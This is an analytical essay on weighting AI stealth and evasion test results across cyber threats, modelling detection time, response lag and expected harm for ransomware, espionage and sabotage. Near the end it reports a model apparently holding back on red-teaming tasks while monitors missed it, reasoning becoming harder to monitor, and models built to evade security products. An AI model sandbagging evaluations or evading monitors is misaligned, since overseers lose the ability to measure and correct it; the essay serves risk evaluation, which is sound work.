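OpenAI had by then retired the web-application challenges, the one measure it had linked to avoiding discovery, because models had become too good at them. OpenAI therefore did not use these challenges in the Critical decision. The automated tests it used instead cover finding flaws, exploiting them and working out how programs function without seeing their source code.

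There is a good case for deciding this way. An attacker can develop an exploit on a private copy of the software, so a victim would have had no way to detect Astra's 41 hours of work on the browser. Stealth starts to matter when somebody uses the exploit, and that person may already be good at hiding. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a mediocre evasion score is a weak reason to withhold safeguards. If OpenAI waited for a strong evasion score before adding safeguards, it could release a model that writes very effective worms without them.

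In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025), OpenAI's Fouad Matin said the main reason for concern was that models could now work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. But he added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." If so, the ability to work for long periods adds less danger to a well-defended network than a model's scores on undefended networks suggest.

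Matin's remark applies to attacks on a live network, not to a search for flaws that attackers run on their own machines. Matin is too confident even about live networks. The AI defender in Balassone and colleagues' simulated military network missed more than 80,000 password guesses, and Hugging Face's defences blocked intrusion attempts for days before anyone reacted. For Matin's remark to hold, a network counts as "defended" only if a person or program acts on the alerts.

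A stronger objection is that OpenAI's cyber range tests of GPT-5.3-Codex were better suited to the attacks its threat model sets aside than to some of those it covers. The threat model covers sustained campaigns for espionage, coercion, disruption or large-scale financial gain, and sets aside opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse. Spies and saboteurs have to hide for much longer than ransomware gangs, but only one of the 15 scenarios tested whether the model could get past detection tools, and none required it to stay hidden for weeks or months.

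For Astra, OpenAI listed three catastrophic scenarios: a worm that exploits a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. These scenarios fit OpenAI's tests somewhat better, because the worm may need no hidden access and the other two need it only until the attacker strikes. OpenAI also asks whether Astra makes it easier to "sustain an intrusion", but none of the cyber tests in its report measures how long the model could stay in a monitored network.

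The labels also hide later progress. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a future model that got past 95% of detection tools would have the same label as Astra, although it would be far more useful to a spy. Safeguards that are stricter than necessary also hinder legitimate security work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to do this more than it ultimately intended, and at first limited advanced use to a small group of testers. These restrictions are easier to justify by Astra's exploits than by anything known about its stealth.

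An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It objects that AI could make human attackers much stronger well before it automates their work. This matters for stealth because a human who already knows how to hide may need the model only for exploits. The commentary worries less about misuse of models that developers host themselves, since people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it became large. That expectation is reasonable for extortion, where victims receive a demand, but less safe for espionage. Anthropic noticed the spies using Claude only after they had broken into several targets.

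### Hiding from victims and hiding from developers

Other developers have also left stealth towards victims optional. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, without a fixed threshold. Its examples included "hard-to-detect" network intrusions, but also complex malware and chains of exploits for unknown flaws, so a model could cause concern without being stealthy. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Stealth counts under that definition only as far as it adds harm, and an evaluator would have to work out how much it adds for each kind of attack.

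The frameworks are more explicit about models that hide from their own developers. Google DeepMind uses "stealth" to mean a model's ability to get around basic oversight, in a separate part of its framework about losing control of AI. OpenAI warns that a highly autonomous model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems, so they would mainly affect hiding from developers.

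OpenAI is also working with the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI companies, on a shared understanding of threat models, including which bottlenecks hold back which attackers. To account for stealth, these threat models would have to separate attackers by their goals.

### Looking for the costly steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues argue in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, that the main danger is that AI could drastically reduce the time, money or skill needed for the demanding steps of an attack. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and attacks that exploit unknown flaws. They used incident records and expert interviews to find the steps attackers struggle with most, then picked tests for the skills those steps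 require.

Rodriguez and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final goal. Evasion and persistence (keeping access) belong mainly to two late stages: installation, when the intruder settles into a machine, and command and control, when the intruder directs it from outside. The researchers say that AI evaluations often overlook these skills and focus on exploiting flaws.

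Their own tests used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, succeeded on 40% of the operational security tasks, which included evading discovery and hiding the attacker's identity, but on only 6.25% of the exploitation tasks. The researchers suggest that hiding depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands than exploitation did. By September 2026 the order had reversed, and Astra scored 100% on exploitation and 52% on evasion. The small rise in evasion means little because the two sets of challenges differ, but the rise in exploitation is too large for that difference to explain.

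When AI speeds up one step of an attack, another step can become the bottleneck. Suppose a spy's operation takes 100 days of skilled work: 60 on exploits, 30 on staying hidden and 10 on everything else. If AI cuts the exploit work to six days, the total falls to 46, and staying hidden takes up 65% of it. Better evasion could then save the spy more time than further progress on exploits, which could save at most six days. Someone building a worm that doesn't need to stay hidden would go from 70 days of work to 16 and would gain almost nothing from better evasion.

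This calculation depends on knowing the attacker's goal, which the seven attack types don't specify. Phishing can begin a theft or a spying campaign. The examples of attacks through unknown flaws include both Stuxnet, which depended on staying hidden, and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which the hackers put a threatening message on employees' screens. An average of how much stealth hinders attacks of that type would not describe either case.

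Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the 40% score that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers keep access undetected. Their tests don't support so broad a conclusion, because the model had only 30 commands per challenge. A test that short can show that the model gets past a particular defence, but not that it could stay hidden for months.

### From capability scores to expected harm

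A measure of stealth covers only part of what determines risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argue that evaluators also need to consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much harm it would let them do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested models as hacking assistants and found that the models usually complied and were moderately accurate. They rated the risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. By the same reasoning, a model's skill at hiding adds little risk if attackers don't need to hide or can already do so without it.

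Swanda also co-wrote the most detailed attempt to quantify this, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents nine risk models, including two for ransomware, two for sabotage of infrastructure and one for espionage. Each model combines four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

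Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 categories, including Defense Evasion. In their model, the attacker has to succeed at every step, so they multiply the steps' probabilities.

One ransomware model covers a capable criminal group that attacks a small company through a flaw in a program exposed to the internet. The group steals and encrypts the company's data, then uses both the theft and the encryption to demand money. The modellers can account for detection by giving Defense Evasion its own probability, or by lowering the probabilities of other steps, such as moving between machines, to allow for the chance of getting caught there. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave Defense Evasion out, or set its probability to 100%, to avoid counting the same risk twice.

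Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and that each 80% already allows for a 10% chance that the defender catches the attacker. The whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Adding a separate step for avoiding detection all five times, with a 59% chance of success, would wrongly cut that to 19% because it counts the risk of detection twice.

Counting detection as part of the other steps avoids the error but makes the effect of stealth harder to see. If AI removed the risk of detection, each step's chance of success would rise from 80% to 89%, and the whole attack's from 33% to 55%. An expert asked only how much AI improves a gang's ability to exploit flaws could miss that entire increase.

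Murray and colleagues use scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, to link AI ability to each quantity. Neither benchmark tests whether a defender notices anything. The nine models suggest that AI helps most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. But evasion's absence from that list is weak evidence that AI helps little with hiding, because some of the models leave evasion out and neither benchmark measures it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

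In the ransomware model, each step also either succeeds or fails. If the company evicts the gang after the data theft but before the encryption, the attack counts as a failure because every step must succeed, even though the gang can still demand money for the data. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore partial success. They also leave out methods that improve an attacker's chances but aren't strictly necessary. Stealth is often one of these methods when a gang needs 20 hours and the company takes a day to respond.

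In the infrastructure models, a more capable group enters the office network of a power company or similar operator, crosses into the systems that control equipment, and sabotages them. Murray and colleagues model small and large facilities separately to see whether AI lets attackers reach better-defended targets. They prefer broad steps to specific techniques here because attackers at this level use methods that are often unknown and vary widely.

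Experts asked for a single probability that an attacker keeps access would have to know how long the attacker plans to wait. One attacker might strike after 11 days, as at the small Polish heat plant, while another waits a year for a crisis. In the simple model above, becoming ten times harder to detect raises an intruder's chance of lasting 11 days by about half, from 61% to 95%, but multiplies the chance of lasting a year by about 13 million.

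In the espionage model, a top-tier state steals data with malware that keeps changing its form. A spy gains more the longer the access lasts, so most of the benefit of stealth would have to appear in the damage from each success rather than in the chance of success. In the simple model, a spy who is ten times stealthier does almost ten times as much damage per success.

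## How much weight should a stealth result get for each threat?

A stealth result should count toward each threat in proportion to how much it changes the expected harm from that threat. Suppose a developer finds that its new model goes unnoticed for twice as long as the last one. If that adds $2 million to the expected damage from spying and nothing to the expected damage from ransomware, the result should count heavily in judging the risk of spying but not the risk of ransomware.

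A stealth result deserves more weight the more it should change an evaluator's estimate of how long the model would stay undetected in a real network, and the more that time affects the harm. It deserves little weight if either the test is poor or the attacker doesn't need to hide.

CSIS, a Washington policy institute, takes a similar view of dangerous abilities in general in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It recommends that evaluators first name the harmful outcome, the attacker and the bottleneck that the model removes. Only then should they ask how much the model improves speed, scale, reliability or concealment, though concealment isn't the bottleneck for many attackers.

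### Condition, multiplier or minor factor

Stealth can play three roles in an attack. It is a requirement if the attack fails without it, such as when a saboteur must keep access to a power company's network for a year before using it. It is a multiplier if each extra undetected day adds to the harm, such as when a spy reads a ministry's email. It is a minor factor if the attacker will finish before anyone can respond, such as when a worm spreads in minutes.

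An evaluator can tell which role applies by asking what would happen if the defender noticed the intruder on the first day and responded at its usual speed. The saboteur would achieve nothing, the spy would get a few days of email instead of a few months, and the worm would do nearly as much damage as it would have done unnoticed.

How much weight a stealth result should get depends on the defender as well as the attack. A company that takes a day to respond can't stop a 20-hour ransomware attack even if it notices the intruder immediately, so stealth matters little there. The very fast defender in the simple model above stops about four in five of these attacks, so stealth is nearly essential against it. Stealth can also matter more for one goal than for another within the same intrusion. The BRICKSTORM intruders, for example, could copy source code quickly but needed months to follow people's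 email.

### How much does 1% more stealth add?

Let m be the average number of days an intruder goes undetected, which is 1/h in the simple model, and let r again be the response lag in days.

An attack that needs t days, where t is longer than r, succeeds with probability P = exp(−(t − r)/m). The derivative of ln P with respect to ln m is (t − r)/m, so a 1% increase in m raises the chance of success by about (t − r)/m per cent. The chance of keeping access until day T follows the same formula, with T in place of t. A spy who collects information worth v a day gets v(m + r) on average, and a 1% increase in m raises that total by m/(m + r) per cent.

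With m = 20 and r = 1, the three formulas give very different answers.

| Attack | Sensitivity | Change for 1% more undetected time |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day attack | (t − r)/m | 0.1% higher chance of success |
| Continuous collection | m/(m + r) | 0.95% larger haul |
| Access held for a year | (T − r)/m | 18.2% higher chance of success |

The sensitivity of collection cannot exceed 1, so doubling the undetected time at most doubles the amount collected. The sensitivity of held access has no such limit. For a timed attack, the sensitivity falls to zero once the response lag is as long as the attack.

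Test scores don't measure m directly, so an evaluator has to estimate how they affect it. Suppose security software accounts for half of an intruder's risk of detection, and staff and outsiders account for the rest. A new model gets past the software 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the software catches it 40% of the time, a fifth less often than before. The total risk falls by a tenth, and m rises from 20 days to about 22. Three-day attacks succeed 1% more often, and the spy's haul grows by 11%. If the software accounted for only a tenth of the risk, the same improvement would raise m by just 2%.

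### Why percentages mislead

The same gain in evasion raises the chance of keeping access for a year from about 1 in 80 million to 1 in 13 million. That is a sixfold increase, but the attack is still almost certain to fail.

Suppose a saboteur who still has access after a year can do $10 billion of damage. With m = 20 days, the expected harm is about $125. Doubling m to 40 days multiplies the chance of success by nearly 9,000, but raises the expected harm to only $1.1 million. Doubling m from 160 days to 320 roughly triples the chance, from 10% to 32%, and adds $2.2 billion to the expected harm.

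The harm added by a small gain in stealth is proportional to the sensitivity multiplied by the chance of success. If x = (T − r)/m, that product is x·exp(−x), which is largest when x = 1. For access held for a year with a one-day response lag, x = 1 when m = 364 days, and a 1% increase in m then adds about 0.37 percentage points to the chance of success. At m = 20 days, the same increase adds about 0.0000002 points. For a three-day attack at m = 20 days, it adds about 0.09 points, hundreds of thousands of times as much, although that attack's sensitivity is far lower.

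A stealth result should therefore count most for held access when the time an attacker can stay undetected approaches the time the attack needs. Before that, the trend matters more than the latest gain. In this example, four doublings of the undetected time raise the expected harm from $125 to $3.2 billion, and most of the increase comes from the last doubling.

Published risk estimates need the same caution. Murray and colleagues express AI's effect on each of their scenarios as a multiple of the risk without AI, but a larger multiple can mean a smaller increase in dollars. Tripling a $1 million risk adds $2 million, while a 10% increase in a $100 million risk adds $10 million. They also estimate the total risk in each scenario, which is more useful for deciding where stealth matters.

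### Weights for seven threats

The required times in this table are rough because they come from the cases described earlier. A low result means defenders in a realistic test noticed the model quickly, and a high result means they seldom noticed it.

| Threat | Required time | Does the harm survive discovery? | Role of stealth | What a low result supports | What a high result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
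| Self-spreading worm | None once released | Yes | Minor factor | No reassurance | Little extra concern |
| Fast data theft | Minutes to days | Yes, the data stays copied | Minor factor, unless the victim responds within hours | No reassurance for slow victims | More thefts from victims that respond fast |
| Ransomware | Under a day to nine days | Yes, stolen data stays copied and services return slowly | Minor factor against slow defenders, nearly a condition against fast ones | Lower risk only for fast defenders | Less protection from a fast response |
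| Theft of a complete AI model | Hours to weeks | Yes, once the copy is complete | Minor factor if copying takes hours, a condition if it takes weeks | Lower risk if the developer limits outgoing data | Less protection from those limits |
| Continuing espionage | Months or years | Partly, because the target can change its plans | Multiplier | A smaller haul, but still a haul | A haul that grows almost in proportion |
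| Sabotage on a date the attacker picks | Days to weeks | Yes, once the damage is done | Condition until the strike | Lower risk if defenders respond before the attacker is ready | A good chance of preparing unnoticed |
| Access held for a future crisis | Months or years | No, if eviction comes first | Condition | Low risk for well-defended targets | Possible serious risk, which needs longer tests |

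A worm that starts from a supplier's software update, as NotPetya did, also needs stealth until its release, like sabotage on a chosen date.

A high stealth result isn't enough to establish high risk for any of these threats, because the attacks also require other skills. A thief needs a model that can break in, and a saboteur attacking a power station needs one that can also work the controls.

### One model against two defenders

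Suppose a new version of a model goes undetected for twice as long as the old one. At a weakly defended company, the average time to notice the intruder rises from 20 days to 40, and the company then needs another ten days to evict it. At a strongly defended company, the average rises from half a day to a full day, and eviction then takes about 15 minutes.

Attackers use the model in three ways. A ransomware gang needs 20 hours and does $10 million of damage if it succeeds. A spy takes information worth $100,000 a day. A saboteur does $1 billion of damage if their access lasts a year.

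| Attack | Defender | Expected harm, old version | Expected harm, new version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Weak | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Ransomware | Strong | $1.9 million | $4.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Spying | Weak | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Spying | Strong | $51,000 | $101,000 | $50,000 |
| Access held for a year | Weak | $20 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
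| Access held for a year | Strong | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically none |

The same improvement in stealth matters most for ransomware at the strong company and for spying at the weak one. It adds nothing to ransomware at the weak company, where the old version already succeeded every time.

The total harm also depends on how many companies are weak and how many are strong. If a gang attacks 900 weak companies and 100 strong ones, doubling the time it goes undetected raises the total expected damage from about $9.2 billion to $9.4 billion, or less than 3%. The real proportions are unknown, but Britain's NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. If the NCSC is right, a stealth result should carry little weight in an estimate of ransomware damage across a whole country, even though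 it matters a lot to a well-defended bank.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows how much the same attacker's results can depend on the defender. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated network of 30 machines, each holding a hidden marker. It found 20 markers when nobody was defending, and 18 to 21 when an AI agent defended a single machine. When AI defenders covered the whole network, it found none. But they did this by making every server unreachable, which a company with customers couldn't do for long.

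### What can a low result support?

A low stealth result can support a claim that a model poses little risk of keeping hidden access to a well-defended target for a year. It can't support a similar claim about fast theft, because the thief may finish before the defender responds, or about attacks on poorly defended victims, who may take weeks to notice what a good security team would notice in an hour.

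Evaluators also need far fewer runs to establish a low result than a high one. If a defender notices the model in all of ten six-hour runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model has less than a 26% chance of going unnoticed for six hours. If that chance stays the same, lasting a year means going unnoticed for 1,460 such periods in a row, which is practically impossible. By contrast, as calculated earlier, showing that a model has even odds of lasting a year takes about 6,300 undetected runs.

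This argument is weakest in assuming a constant chance of detection, because an intruder who gets in and then does nothing is much harder to notice. If the model became 1,000 times harder to detect after the first six hours, the ten runs would still be consistent with an almost 4% chance of it staying undetected for the year. That may be too high a risk to accept when the target is a national power grid. Evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by leaving the model's hidden access in the test network after each run and measuring how long the defender takes to find it.

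Quick detection is reassuring only if the defender then removes the intruder. In another network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one defender was a small model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, partly because it didn't change the stolen passwords. An evaluator who recorded only the time to detection would have rated the attacker's stealth as very low and underestimated the risk.

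A test without defenders, such as AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, does not show whether a model's stealth is low or high. The missing result should not reassure a weakly defended company, because the model took over a network of that kind.

### If people do the hiding

A skilled human operator could supply the stealth that a model lacks. CSIS describes AI as filling some of the gaps in an attacker's existing resources. An intelligence service that is already good at hiding may need help with breaking in.

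Suppose a state's hackers can break into 12 weakly defended utilities a year by hand and stay undetected for an average of 400 days, about as long as the BRICKSTORM intruders. Each foothold then has a 41% chance of lasting a year, so about five survive. Now suppose the invented model does the break-ins instead. It works ten times faster, but defenders would notice it after only 20 days on average. The model spends two days in each of 120 utilities and then hands over to the humans. Its lower stealth reduces each foothold's chance of lasting a year to 37%, but about 45 survive, so the threat is nine times larger despite the model's low stealth result.

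Some evidence suggests that AI helps the most skilled attackers less. In Murray and colleagues' model of espionage by a top-tier state, late-2025 AI reduced the expected harm because small decreases in several factors added up. The estimates came from language models playing cybersecurity experts, which predicted that the tools would hinder skilled operators. Murray and colleagues attribute some of the reduction to the narrow ranges these simulated experts gave. The estimates also predate the models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range, so they are a poor guide to what a state could do with AI now.

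The objection is therefore right about attacks that humans and AI carry out together. A low stealth result for the model is evidence only about operations that the model runs by itself. To assess joint operations, an evaluator would need to compare how skilled people perform with and without the model.

Well-defended targets are safer even from a joint operation. If humans were 20 times harder to detect than the invented model, the strong company would still notice them after ten days on average, and their chance of lasting a year undetected would be negligible. This holds only if the company watches all its equipment, which the BRICKSTORM victims did not do.

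### If failed attempts are cheap

An attacker who gets caught can try again, and AI makes each attempt cheaper. The old version of the invented model succeeds in only 19% of its ransomware attacks on strongly defended companies. A gang that attacks 11 such companies still has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

Ransomware gangs can largely make up for a lack of stealth by attacking repeatedly, because each attempt costs little compared with the ransom they demand. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost about $50, so 11 attempts at that price would cost $550. Real attacks would probably cost more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the range and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But even at $5,000 each, 11 attempts would cost $55,000, less than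 3% of the $2 million that gangs typically demand from large companies.

Providers can't limit how often attackers repeat an attempt with open-weight models. AISI found that open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by six to ten months in 2025, and that the gap later narrowed. It cautions that these findings don't predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's.

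Repetition helps much less when an attacker needs to keep hidden access for a year. The old version has about a 1 in 50 million chance of lasting that long at a weakly defended company. An attacker who broke into 1,000 such companies would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of keeping access to any of them for the year.

Returning after each eviction is a better strategy. An intruder who always gets back into the weak company within a week has access 81% of the time, because each stay lasts 30 days on average. Against the strong company, the same intruder has access only 7% of the time. But an intruder who could get back in within 5 hours and 18 minutes, the time of the fastest Zero Energy run, would have access to the strong company 70% of the time without being any stealthier.

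That would take about 500 break-ins a year at the same company. A well-defended company would close the route long before then, or disconnect the system that the intruder kept reaching. Still, a claim of low risk has to include evidence about how quickly an evicted model can return, which a low stealth result doesn't provide.

### If attack and defence both speed up

AI could make these weights out of date by speeding up both attackers and defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. The last two uses would shorten the undetected time and the response lag, while faster attackers would shorten the required time.

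If AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster, t, r and m all shrink by the same factor, so (t − r)/m stays the same. An attack that used to take three days now takes about seven hours and succeeds as often as before. But a spy who wants next month's emails still has to wait for them to be sent, and a saboteur preparing for a crisis over Taiwan still has to wait for the crisis. Faster defence therefore hurts spies and saboteurs even if attackers speed up just as much.

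The table's baseline is an average of 20 days undetected and a one-day response lag. For access held for a year, it assumes an intruder ten times harder to detect.

| What becomes ten times faster | Three-day attack | Continuous collection | Access held for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 90% | 21 days' worth | 16% |
| Attack only | 100% | 21 days' worth | 16% |
| Defence only | 23% | 2.1 days' worth | About 1 in 84 million |
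| Both | 90% | 2.1 days' worth | About 1 in 84 million |

Stealth stops mattering for the three-day attack if only attackers speed up, but it matters much more if only defenders do, with the attack's sensitivity rising from 0.1 to about 1.5. An evaluator therefore has to guess which side will adopt AI faster. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to, so they leave improvements in defence out of their models. The divide that the NCSC expects suggests that both may happen at once, with well-run organisations moving towards the bottom rows of the table while the rest stay near the top.

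This gives more reason to rely on a low stealth result when the threat is year-long access to a well-defended target, but less reason for other targets. A small company that still checks its alerts once a week, for example, will face attackers who need only hours and can finish before anyone reads the alerts.

### If the test understates the model

A model may hide much better when told to. Dawson and Wood gave their agents neutral instructions, and some of the mistakes they describe look easy to prevent. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the task harmlessly and then altered an existing project. An instruction to stop once it had its proof might have prevented this. But another agent described a harmless approach in its reasoning and then failed to follow it, so instructions may not prevent every mistake.

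Models do better when evasion is the task itself. *BypassGym* (Yuan, 2026) asked five lightweight models to produce programs that six commercial security products wouldn't stop from running. The best model succeeded in nearly all its runs, although one product blocked two-thirds of the attempts against it. The test gave the models detailed feedback on what the products had detected, which a real victim wouldn't provide. Running one program unhindered is also far easier than staying hidden in a company for months. Even so, the results suggest that a model's middling score on a test with neutral instructions is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it.

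Models may also hold back during tests. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that monitoring the model through its written reasoning had become substantially harder. These findings make Astra's 52% score in Irregular's evasion tests less reassuring, though they don't show that it held back there.

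The amount of computing power a model gets during a test also matters. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two of AISI's ranges and found that the models kept getting further as they received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Those ranges didn't measure stealth, but a model with enough computing power to plan each step more carefully might well make fewer conspicuous mistakes. A low stealth result from a test with little computing power may therefore reflect that limit more than the model's ability.

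The best reply to these objections is to calculate how wrong the test would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator thinks the highest acceptable chance of the model keeping access for a year is 10%. To reach that limit against the strong company, the old version of the invented model would have to stay undetected for an average of 159 days instead of half a day, more than 300 times as long. Against the weak company, it would have to last an average of 154 days instead of 20, less than eight times as long.

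The BRICKSTORM intruders give some idea of how much skill can help, since they went undetected for about 20 times as long as the ordinary intruder in the simple model. If the right instructions let the invented AI model go undetected 20 times as long, its chance of lasting a year at the weak company would rise from 1 in 50 million to 41%, while its chance at the strong company would remain negligible. An evaluator can therefore rely on a low result for the strong company even if the test badly underestimated the AI model, but not for the weak one.

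Even a conclusion with a wide margin applies only to the version evaluators tested. After a later version of Mythos Preview outperformed the first, AISI warned that large jumps in ability don't always come with a new model release. Developers would need to repeat the stealth tests whenever they substantially retrain a model or give it better tools.
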